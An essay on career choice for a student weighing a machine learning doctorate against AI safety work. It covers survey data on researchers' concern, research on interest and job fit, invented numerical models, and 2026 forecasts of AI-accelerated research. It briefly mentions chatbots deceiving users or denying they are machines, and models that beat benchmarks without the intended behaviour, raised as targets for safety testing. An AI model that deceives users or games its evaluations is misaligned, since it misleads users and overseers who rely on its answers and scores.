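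In the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, had a response rate of 10% and analysed 1,580 replies. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. The answers also depend heavily on wording. When the same survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098 instead of 2042. Comparing rounds avoids some of these problems because the method stayed much the same, so the rise in concern is more believable than the exact level.

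*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine learning researchers knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least also worried least. Teaching them more might therefore raise concern. But the concern may come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

The newest survey is much weaker evidence, and there is no earlier round to compare it with. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026, after a summer of security incidents. Almost 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5% expected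 AI to be good in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. That figure probably comes from the same survey and combines the two answers.

Beliefs like these are not yet field values. Safety papers were still a small share of Silva's count in 2025, although half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed a few months earlier put the chance of an extreme disaster at 10% or more. A researcher can be seriously worried and still spend her week on benchmark scores, because those will get her next paper accepted. She may also keep her worries to herself, which leads her colleagues to underestimate how many people share them.

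### From universities to companies

Conference organizers have also lost some of their influence over the field. In Birhane's sample, the share of papers with an author at a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. The share with an author at one of the largest technology companies rose from 13% to 47%, or to 66% if funding ties are included. Universities still had a connection to 81% of the later papers, so at that point companies were sharing the work with universities more than replacing them.

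Industry's advantage over academia has since grown. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Less than a decade earlier, an academic could have trained a language model on a handful of chips. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay for technical staff at OpenAI.

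Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their rules from around 2022, as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for anything unflattering. He said people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Another former researcher said claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. These are only two people's accounts, but they describe a powerful way to pass on values, because young researchers who see which papers the company holds back soon learn which questions to avoid.

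A rule at NeurIPS can achieve only so much, because it applies only to submitted work. AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably under-represents people at frontier companies for a similar reason, since it found respondents through conferences where those companies publish less and less. No good survey fills the gap. The nonprofit Palisade Research has released interviews with twelve current and former employees, several of them very worried. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

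Universities still train many of the people companies hire. In the model's terms, professors help set r, the values recruits bring to a company, while the company's managers have most control over λ, the pressure on recruits to adopt the company's values. This pressure produces the value drift already described in individuals, but across a whole workforce. If λ is 0.8, a professor who raises her graduates' concern for safety by 10 points has raised it by only 2 once they have settled in.

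Safety research has largely moved out of universities as well, into companies and nonprofits, but a smaller group of people shapes its values. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told the publication Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Safety researchers responded by building their own training programmes and publishing on their own forums. Academics now treat the subject as fashionable, but some complain that newcomers to safety ignore existing work and rediscover published methods.

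The recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact computations inside a network, shows how quickly a small group can steer research. Hendrycks called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that even researchers from other traditions were taking up the method, partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its own work on it. Whatever the method's merits, these institutions made it popular within a few years, far faster than anyone could have by training doctoral students one at a time.

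### What one person can still change

A professor who supervises 20 doctoral students over a career has little effect on machine learning as a field, but in a subfield of 500 people those students are 4% of the total. If five of them become professors and train 20 students each, that adds 100 researchers with a somewhat similar outlook. Each generation also picks up other values, so at λ = 0.8 the first professor's influence on the second generation is strong only if the students stay somewhere that shares the professor's outlook. A professor can help by sending students to groups with similar standards and by judging job candidates on work that the usual measures miss.

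A conference organiser's rule affects thousands of people at once, but the next organiser can weaken it if authors dislike it. The more promising reforms give reviewers something specific to check and make it count towards acceptance. An organiser could also give a prize to the paper that most convincingly breaks an accepted defence, so that careful criticism helps a researcher's career.

Funders can act fastest, since they can pay for jobs that nobody else would create. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI, according to the publication Transformer, which it also funds. In a small field, such a funder can change both who enters and what they learn. Its mistakes spread just as quickly, because researchers who disagree with it have few other places to apply. Azoulay's results suggest that funders should keep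 some money for capable outsiders, especially where one person or laboratory dominates, though a grant may not be enough to persuade them to compete.

The student has none of these positions, and it would take her a decade or more to reach one. She could still build a benchmark during her doctorate. The test of whether chatbots admit to being machines, for example, might take her a year. If other researchers adopt her benchmark, they will spend years trying to do well on it, including people at companies who don't know why she built it. A popular benchmark that only tracked general ability would waste other people's time as well as hers. Most benchmarks never catch on, but even if nobody used hers, it would still give her a thesis chapter.

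## How much passion and personal fit should count

To build such a benchmark, the student would spend a year inventing distressed users and checking thousands of chatbot replies. She might love or hate this work. Advisers disagree about how much that should count, partly because they mean different things by "passion".

Passion can mean an interest someone already has, such as training small models at weekends because she likes watching them learn. It can also mean an interest that grows with skill, as when somebody finds statistics dull until she becomes good at it. People also call it passion when someone is committed to a cause and will do whatever work it needs. Commitment to a cause and interest in the work don't always occur together. A student can care intensely about extinction and still be bored by every experiment that bears on it, and an engineer can love training models regardless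 of how they are used.

Personal fit is broader than passion because it also depends on ability and on who else might do the job. Advisers mostly agree that fit matters, but they disagree about whether what someone enjoys today is a good sign of it.

### The case for following an existing interest

Interest matters in research because much of the work is unsupervised, and a supervisor can't make a student curious. An interested researcher reads papers that nobody assigned and may investigate an odd result that a bored colleague would ignore. One experienced adviser guesses that becoming world-class at anything takes 30 to 80 good hours a week, for 45 to 50 weeks a year, over at least five years. Even the low end is 6,750 hours, which few people could put into work they dislike.

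Karnofsky puts role before cause early in a career, partly because the role is harder to change later. A great salesperson can move to an organisation with a different mission fairly easily, but would struggle to become equally great at something else. By this reasoning, a student who loves running experiments should become excellent at them and can choose her cause later. Bencsits argues in *The underestimated importance of passion in EA career advice* that effective altruists consider passion but give it too little priority.

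### The case of 80,000 Hours against it

In *We reviewed over 60 studies about what makes for a dream job*, Todd argues against the advice to "follow your passion". Many people have no passion that could become a job. In a survey of 500 Canadian students, almost 90% named something in music, art or sport as their greatest passion, but under 3% of Canadian jobs were in sport or the arts. Interests also change more than people expect, and people who start from a passion may rule out work they would have come to love.

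Todd's example is Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote the paper on near-term and long-term AI with Prunkl. She loved philosophy as an undergraduate and considered graduate school, but doubted that she would find it fulfilling if she made no difference. After trying several paths, she settled on psychology and public policy, grew passionate about them, and became director of AI policy at a think tank. But Todd is an adviser who chose her as a success story, so we can't infer from her case how many people switched fields and stayed bored.

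The Canadian survey is a poor guide to the student's case, because machine learning researchers are in far more demand than ice hockey players and she already has three offers. Todd's point about changing interests applies better to her, since doctoral students often change topic.

80,000 Hours thinks that once a person has found some promising paths, fit is often the most important factor in choosing between them. But the organization doubts that people can discover their fit by asking themselves what they love.

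### Interest and performance

Most research on the question uses Holland types, which sort interests into six categories, such as artistic and enterprising. Interest fit is how closely a person's profile matches the job's.

*Vocational Interests and Performance* (Nye, Su and colleagues, 2012) pooled 60 studies and about 568 correlations, and found that interests were related to both performance and persistence, at work and in education. *Are you interested?* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2011) pooled 74 studies and reached a different conclusion about how much a match between interests and the job adds. To settle the disagreement, *Interest congruence and performance* (Nye and colleagues, 2017) gathered 92 studies and 1,858 correlations. Performance correlated at 0.32 with interest fit, but at only 0.16 with interest scores that take no account of the job.

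A correlation of 0.32 means that fit accounts for about a tenth of the variation in performance. That sounds feeble, but hardly anything predicts performance well. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* gives figures from a 2022 reanalysis of the methods employers use to choose staff, including these:

| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
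| Work sample (a short graded task like the job) | 0.33 |
| Test of general intelligence | 0.31 |
| Interest match (Holland types) | 0.24 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

80,000 Hours calls interest match one of the worst predictors, and it ranks tenth of the thirteen methods in the full list. But it scores only 0.09 lower than a work sample, which 80,000 Hours recommends, and higher than an interviewer's general impression. The organisation softened its view somewhat in a 2020 note on *How important is fitting in at work?* (2013), acknowledging that newer studies had found more positive results.

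These figures apply only loosely to research careers. Writing a robustness thesis and building a test for deception would fall under nearly the same Holland type, since both consist mostly of reading papers, writing code and analysing experiments. The studies are more relevant to someone choosing between research and sales. Messerer, Merkle and colleagues also report that researchers dispute whether matching people to occupations is the right way to measure fit in education.

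It is also unclear what causes the correlation. People tend to like what they are good at, so part of it may be due to ability. But the studies mostly cover people who wanted the job, and leaving out those who would have hated it makes interest look less important than it is.

A doctorate is partly training, and interest may matter more in training than on the job. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that scores on a single type of interest had a correlation of 0.26 with performance in training and 0.14 with performance on the job. According to NCDA, an American association for career counsellors, Terrance Tracey and Steve Robbins followed 80,574 students at 87 colleges for five years and found that those whose subject suited their interests got better grades. But getting good grades in set courses is quite different from finding a new research question.

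### Interest and satisfaction

Interest in the work predicts job satisfaction less well than most people expect. Kevin Hoff and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of 39,602 people, published between 1949 and 2016, and found a real but modest relation between the two. Hoff told Fickman, in *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction*, that the organisation, supervisor, colleagues and pay also matter, and that interest seems more important for performance than for satisfaction.

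A separate meta-analysis of 93 studies supports this, with correlations of 0.29 for performance, 0.24 for satisfaction and 0.13 for how long people stay in a job. The low correlation for staying in a job counts against the view that the main benefit of interest is persistence.

These averages may hide stronger effects. *Misfit matters* (2021) argues that most earlier studies used a single score for fit, which treats too much of something the same as too little. A student who likes coding might not mind a job with more of it than she wants, but be miserable in a job with none. In two large samples, too much and too little often had different effects.

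Todd reports that freedom in how to do the work, clear tasks, variety, and feedback correlate about twice as strongly with job satisfaction as a match with the worker's interests does. A doctorate usually offers plenty of freedom, but a student may wait months to hear whether her work is any good. She can ask the professor's current students how often they get comments. Their answers may tell her more about whether she would be happy there than her interest in robustness research would.

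### Whether people find interests or develop them

O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton (2018), in *Implicit Theories of Interest*, studied what people believe about interests. People with a fixed theory think interests already exist and have to be found, while those with a growth theory think people develop them. The five studies had 470 participants in total (Stanford News, *Instead of 'finding your passion,' try developing it, Stanford scholars say*, 2018).

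In the early studies, students who saw themselves as either technical or humanities people read one article from each area. Those with a fixed theory were less open to the article outside their own area. In the fourth study, people with a fixed theory were more likely to expect limitless motivation once they had found their passion. In the fifth, the researchers induced one theory or the other and showed participants a video about black holes, which fascinated most of them. Participants then read a difficult scientific article on the same subject. Their interest fell within minutes, and it fell most among those who had been led to hold the fixed theory.

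Losing interest in an article is very different from losing interest in a five-year thesis. The studies also tested the effects of a belief, so they don't show whether the student herself would come to enjoy testing models for deception. Association for Psychological Science's *Do You Discover Your Passion, or Cultivate It?* notes that nobody yet knew whether changing such beliefs had lasting effects. Progress Focused's *Growth mindset intervention increases interest in math and science* (2023) describes later work by the same psychologists and a colleague, including a pilot in which 175 students took a 30-minute online module. It reports that teaching students to see interests as developable can raise their interest and even their grades in required courses.

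O'Keefe's example of the danger is close to the student's situation. In Government Executive's *'Find Your Passion' Is Awful Advice* (2018), he describes someone who moves from lab to lab, waiting for a topic that overwhelms her with emotion as she walks in.

Believing in a perfect job match may do little harm in the end. In another group of studies, people who thought passion comes from finding the right job said they had felt better suited to theirs at the start than people who thought passion develops. But the World Economic Forum's *Why you don't have to find the perfect job fit* (2015) reports that by the time of the survey they were no more passionate or satisfied, and earned about the same. The studies were small, with 98 to 272 people, mostly in their thirties and forties, according to Gersema in *Fulfillment at Work*. They probably missed anyone who had given up and left the workforce.

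### How much interest adds to output

An illustration with invented assumptions allows a comparison between interest and the importance of a problem. Suppose the logarithm of researchers' output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and interest fit has a correlation of 0.3 with it. For somebody whose interest is x standard deviations above average,

expected output = c × e^(0.3x)

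where c is the same for everyone. Two standard deviations more interest therefore multiplies expected output by e^0.6, or about 1.8. That is a large difference in interest, roughly the gap between a person who is keener than 84% of her peers and one who is keener than only 16%.

The standard deviation of 1 is realistic enough. 80,000 Hours cites a study of several fields in which the top tenth of contributors produced about half the work and the bottom half about 15%. With a standard deviation of 1, the top tenth would produce 39% and the bottom half 16%. Raising it to 1.28 would change those shares to 50% and 10% and increase the multiplier from 1.8 to 2.2.

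The claimed differences in importance between problems are much larger. According to the publisher's description of Todd's book *80,000 Hours*, some careers have hundreds of times more impact than others. Even if one problem matters only ten times as much as another, the student would need to be 7.7 standard deviations more interested in the less important one for interest alone to make up the difference, and nobody's interests differ that much. If the tenfold claim is right and she can do both jobs, she should choose the more important one, even if it bores her.

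### Replies to the calculation

She may be unable to do one of the jobs at all. The formula only lowers the output of someone who hates her work, but a doctoral student who hates hers may leave without a thesis, and a bored applicant may never get hired. Suppose she has a 90% chance of finishing a thesis she enjoys and a 50% chance of finishing one she finds dull, and an unfinished thesis is worth nothing. The enjoyable topic's advantage then grows by another factor of 1.8, to 3.3 altogether.

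Interest also deserves more weight if the value of research grows faster than output, for example because a few breakthroughs matter and ordinary papers don't. On the same assumptions, a person one standard deviation above average in interest has a 1.7% chance of being among the most productive 1% of researchers, against 0.3% for a person one standard deviation below. If value doesn't grow faster than output, these exceptional researchers don't change the comparison, because the multiplier of 1.8 already includes their extra output.

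The tenfold figure is also much less reliable than the studies of interest. The neglectedness argument's factor of 20 fell to about 4.5 under a different assumed rate of diminishing returns. Suppose the student first assumes that two problems are equally important, then reads an estimate that one matters ten times as much. If the errors in such estimates have the same variance as the real differences between problems, her best guess should move only halfway on a logarithmic scale, to √10, or about 3.2 times. If the errors have three times that variance, it should move a quarter of the way, to about 1.8 times, which is no more than the effect of interest in the illustration.

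The estimated effect of interest could shrink too. If half of the 0.3 correlation is due to ability, two standard deviations of interest add only 35%. I would still trust the order of magnitude. Strong interest might double or triple what a person achieves if it also determines whether she finishes, but it can't make work on an unimportant problem valuable.

### Two students with opposite tastes

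Suppose the student loves mainstream machine learning and finds research on long-term risk dull. With the figures above, the robustness thesis gains a factor of 3.3 from her interest and her better chance of finishing, while the nonprofit's work gains 3.2 from its importance. These are nearly equal, so she should find out what bores her about the research. If it is long arguments about hypothetical machines, her work at the nonprofit may involve very little of that. Testing for deception takes a lot of skill at turning research ideas into working models, which Gleave lists separately from choosing which ideas to pursue.

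If the experiments themselves bore her, she has good reason to accept the doctorate and look for a thesis on chatbots that deny being machines, or on another topic relevant to stronger systems. Her enthusiasm is not a reason to take the company's job on training software, because being well suited to a job increases the harm a person can do in it as well as the good.

A classmate has the same grades and the opposite tastes. The job she would enjoy more is also the more important one, so the nonprofit is the obvious choice if it will hire her. She should make sure that she likes the work as well as the cause, since many people enjoy reading about existential risk but fewer enjoy finding out why an automated test crashed. If she follows Critch's advice to learn first, she risks dropping out of a doctorate that bores her. Gleave says that most advisers let students spend some time on beneficial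 AI, especially later on, but that students should check beforehand.

She may also prefer proofs to code. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work, was open to hiring people with no research background. According to 80,000 Hours, the center looked for people who were creative, had experience with algorithms or proofs, knew a broad range of mathematics and computer science, and had thought about alignment at length.

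Their best choices could change if they coordinate. Suppose the nonprofit has one post and the professor has one place. The student would do 12 units of good as a tester and 10 in the doctorate, while her classmate would do 9 as a tester and 3 in the doctorate. If the student becomes the tester and her classmate takes the doctorate, they do 15 units in total. If they swap, they do 19. So the student should take the doctorate, even though she would be the better tester.

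### Cheap tests of fit

80,000 Hours recommends testing personal fit in stages, starting with the quickest tests. The student could read about each job for two to five hours, then spend two hours talking to someone who does it and another two getting a friend's opinion. Three more conversations and a book or two would take about 20 hours. She would try a project of one to four weeks only after that, and an internship or a course lasting months only after the project. She has already passed another test three times by applying for jobs, which 80,000 Hours considers informative because employers have seen many people succeed and fail.

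Research engineers can try a more demanding test. A hiring manager at Anthropic told 80,000 Hours that anyone who could write a complex new feature or fix a very serious bug in a major machine learning library within a few weeks would get an interview straight away. For a longer trial, Gleave suggested in 2020 that would-be doctoral students also apply for residencies (temporary research jobs at companies), since they could start the doctorate a year later.

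The most useful test for the student would be to spend two weeks trying to break a published defence and another two testing an open model for deception. Two weeks is long enough for something to go wrong, and the black-hole experiment suggests that excitement before the first difficulty is a poor guide. Early boredom is also a poor guide because, as 80,000 Hours points out, enjoyment can follow expertise. She should decide beforehand what each result would mean, and have both projects judged by someone who doesn't know which she preferred.

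| Result | What she should do |
|---|---|
| Both go about equally well | Choose the more important problem |
| The dull project grows on her once she can do it | Lean towards the nonprofit |
| She does the dull project well but dreads it | Try a different topic or mentor before ruling it out |
| She can't finish it, and people who hire for such work think it poor | Take the doctorate |

One weak project shouldn't decide her choice. Work samples correlate with later performance at only 0.33, so a result one standard deviation below average predicts performance a third of a standard deviation below. In the illustration, that lowers her expected output by 28%, not enough to cancel a threefold difference in importance. 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five experts' opinions of her chances, and stopping the investigation when her best guess no longer changes.

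Testing personal fit sometimes leads people to a job they hadn't considered. One researcher who had worked on the robustness of language models almost turned down an offer to help run an AI safety group in Cambridge, but accepted it, planning to return to research after a year. The researcher enjoyed parts of running an organisation more than research, and a year later was managing the staff and programmes of a larger one.

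## How the time remaining changes the answer

Most routes to influence in mainstream machine learning take years that the student may not have. If she starts the doctorate in autumn 2027, she will probably finish between 2031 and 2033. Suppose a university hires her straight away and she takes on her first doctoral student in 2034. By about 2039, she will have seen that student graduate and may sit on hiring and conference committees. The plan could work very well if people make the most important decisions about AI in the 2040s. If they make them in 2029, she will still be a doctoral student with two or three published papers, and will probably have little influence on those decisions.

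She could be useful at the nonprofit much sooner, perhaps after a year of learning the job. Her choice therefore depends partly on how soon companies and governments will either get very powerful AI under control or fail to.

### Forecasts in 2026

Recent forecasts differ by more than twenty years. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

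The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Forecasts by users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fall in between.

| Forecasters | Published | Event | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
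| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | June 2026 | AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts | June 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since AI could surpass machine learning researchers years before it surpasses lawyers and accountants. The older forecasts also predate a November report on AI research at Anthropic, which was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates.

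The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly. In April, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group reported that Brendan Halstead still saw a one-in-five chance that no automated coder would arrive by 2035. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman researcher was about 2030 until the November report, and is now 2027. A forecast that moves three years in three months could move back just as fast, so it is a poor basis for a five-year commitment to either kind of work.

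The November forecast combines several methods, with median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even people who fear an AI takeover mostly expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

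### Measurements from inside the companies

The report that changed these forecasts came from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and on interviews with staff. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores the figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

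METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so its help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the summary of the Hugging Face investigation, had predicted a smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If progress stays twice as fast as before, the student's five-year doctorate will span what used to be ten years of progress.

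However, the estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

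Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also cited METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

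The companies publish their own measures too. In September, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that humans had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

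In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks have misled forecasters. Real research is messier than a test a computer can mark. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released it. He and METR could both be right, since METR's figure covers well-defined tasks and his covers everyday work.

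### A comparison with invented numbers

To illustrate how much the date could matter, suppose the student's direct work adds 1 unit of good a year after one year of training. The mainstream path adds 0.2 units a year of useful research from the start and, from year 6, another 1.5 units a year of influence. This influence fades by either 2% or 8% a year. In the earlier model, if a tenth of the field's members are new each year, a reform fades by 2% a year when the field moulds recruits strongly and by 8% when it moulds them weakly.

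If the decisive period comes after T years, the totals are:

direct work = T − 1

mainstream path = 0.2T + 1.5 × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(T−6))

Here k is 0.98 for slow fading and 0.92 for fast fading, and the second term is zero until year 6. After ten years she has five years' worth of influence. Influence from the latest year counts in full, while influence from the earliest has faded four times. With slow fading, the total influence is 1.5 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.96 + 0.94 + 0.92), or 7.2 units. Her research adds 2, for a total of 9.2.

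| Decisive period | Direct work | Mainstream path, slow fading | Mainstream path, fast fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After 10 years | 9 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| After 25 years | 24 | 29.9 | 20.2 |

More time doesn't always favour the mainstream path. It takes the lead in year 10 if fading is slow, but never does if fading is fast. In that case it comes closest in year 13, with 11.7 units to the direct path's 12.

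The inputs favor the mainstream path by assuming that she is certain to become influential almost as soon as she graduates. Even with slow fading, she would need a 76% chance of getting that influence for the mainstream path to do better than direct work over 25 years, and a 97% chance over ten. But the inputs also favor direct work, by assuming that its results never go out of date. If all research results also lost 8% of their value a year, the 25-year totals with fast fading would be 10.8 for direct work and 17.4 for the mainstream path.

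Her thesis topic could matter as much as the forecasts. If she studied deception in chatbots, which raised her useful research from 0.2 to 0.5 units a year, she would have 1.5 units after three years, not far below the 2 from direct work. After ten years she would have 11.4 even with fast fading, provided the influence still arrived.

These totals leave out any harm from speeding up AI. After ten years with slow fading, the mainstream path leads by only 0.2 units, so harm of about 0.02 units a year would erase its lead. After 25 years it leads by 5.9 units, and the harm would have to be 0.24 units a year, more than her useful research adds. The earlier rough estimate for an average capabilities researcher was a loss of two months of safety work for each year in the job. If a unit is a year of direct work, that is 0.17 units a year, enough to reverse the ten-year result but not the 25-year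 one. A robustness thesis should do less harm than that, and good training software could do more.

Direct work can also speed up AI development, as research on human feedback may have done. To erase direct work's lead after three years, the resulting harm would have to exceed that of the mainstream path by 0.47 units a year. After 25 years with fast fading, an excess of only 0.15 units a year would be enough.

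### Why the average date is a bad guide

Suppose the student thinks the decisive period is equally likely to come in 3 years or in 25. The average is 14 years, but she doesn't expect it to come then. If she planned for year 14, assuming slow fading, she would choose the mainstream path, which yields 15.3 units compared with 13 for the direct path. With that choice, she would accomplish 1.4 units less than on the direct path if the period came in 3 years, and 5.9 units more if it came in 25.

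The mainstream path is still the better bet unless a unit of good is worth more than about 4.2 times as much in the short case. It could be worth that much if the field is still small and governments are unprepared, because one more competent person would then make a larger difference. But Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. If no such plan exists, three years of testing may achieve little unless it helps persuade people to slow down.

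In an interview on the 80,000 Hours site in 2026, Todd suggested thinking about three scenarios:

- AI companies automate their research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030.
- Bottlenecks, such as slower growth in computing power, delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

Some people argue for acting as if the first scenario is true because it is the most dangerous and the most neglected. If they are wrong, they can usually do something else later. Todd objects that many people can do little in that scenario. Someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so the graduate may do more good by preparing for the second scenario, despite the risk of being too late.

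Todd's compromise is to plan for a date a little later than the shortest forecasts. People become more able to help as they gain experience, but each contribution becomes less valuable as more people take up the problem. If that value falls by 20% a year, waiting is worthwhile only while a person's ability grows by more than 25% a year, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A student might manage that for several years, but a professor of 55 almost certainly can't. The professor should therefore concentrate on what she can do now, such as advising a regulator or moving her laboratory to more urgent questions. The student has more reason to build skills, but she still has to multiply the gain by the chance that she will be ready in time.

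Todd's own history shows how valuable an early start can be. Around 2016, 80,000 Hours told readers it was a good time to work on AI. He says the people who listened are now often senior in nonprofits, safety teams and governments, which they had ten years to achieve. He kept building the effective altruism movement instead, and almost wishes he had taken the advice. But he is recalling people who succeeded, and is less likely to hear about those who followed the same advice and got nowhere.

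### If AI systems do much of the research

Todd thinks that once AI can do AI research, each company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers. If 10,000 people worked alongside them, humans would make up about 0.1% of the field. In the simple model of a field's values, which counts every researcher equally, changing the outlook of all 10,000 people would hardly affect the average.

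People would still have influence out of proportion to their numbers as long as they decided what the AI researchers worked on. OpenAI said in September that "people still set our research priorities". But those people are mostly company leaders, and a conference committee has no authority over an experiment that a company runs privately and never publishes. The student could spend years earning respect among academics and gain influence over a shrinking share of the research.

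The field's values might also persist in the AI systems themselves. Models learn from published papers, and developers use benchmarks to decide which versions to keep. If those papers and benchmarks reward record scores above everything else, AI systems that do research may learn to pursue record scores too. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is right, a benchmark that the student publishes in 2028 could matter more than the students she would teach in the 2030s, because companies might use it while they were still developing their first AI researchers. But they might equally train a model that beats the benchmark without acquiring the behaviour she wanted.

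A lot depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Anthropic's Opus 5 already matches human experts at this on tasks with checkable answers. Whether a line of research is good for society doesn't have a checkable answer, so people might keep making that judgement after they stop designing experiments. Or they might hand it over to AI because reviewing every decision would slow their company down.

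The effect on junior posts is likely to come sooner. Todd expects organisations to have fewer people in routine office jobs and more managers supervising AI agents. This supports what safety organisations said about needing fewer junior staff within a few years. A student who finishes in 2032 may find that the junior research job she was training for has disappeared, along with her chance to work up to a post where colleagues listen to her.

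But partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. Todd says that engineers feel busier because each now manages several AI agents, and that they can't review the code fast enough. He expects skills close to AI research to gain value until AI can do nearly everything. The student would benefit from learning to check AI-written experiments before most of her competitors do. She might learn this quickly at the nonprofit, where she would look for ways models mislead people. She could also learn it during a doctorate if she used agents heavily and had a supervisor who could still tell a sound experiment from one that only looks sound.

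Even someone who takes an entry-level job at a frontier AI company may run out of time, because the company could automate its research before she has earned her managers' attention.

### Whether to start the doctorate

The student could change careers during the next 25 years. She could start the doctorate and leave if time looks short, or work at the nonprofit first and start the doctorate if time looks long. The table applies the earlier invented figures to both plans, with slow fading. It assumes that two years of a doctorate would replace her year of training at the nonprofit, and that she can tell whether time is short or long when she has to decide.

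| Plan | Decisive period after 3 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit throughout | 2 | 24 |
| Doctorate throughout | 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Doctorate, leaving after two years if time is short | 1.4 | 29.9 |
| Nonprofit, starting the doctorate after one year if time is long | 2 | 28.7 |

If the two cases are equally likely, both flexible plans do better on average than staying at the nonprofit throughout. Compared with leaving the doctorate early, delaying it produces 1.2 fewer units in the long case and 0.6 more in the short one, so delaying is the better plan if a unit is worth more than about twice as much when time is short. With fast fading, she should stay at the nonprofit in both cases.

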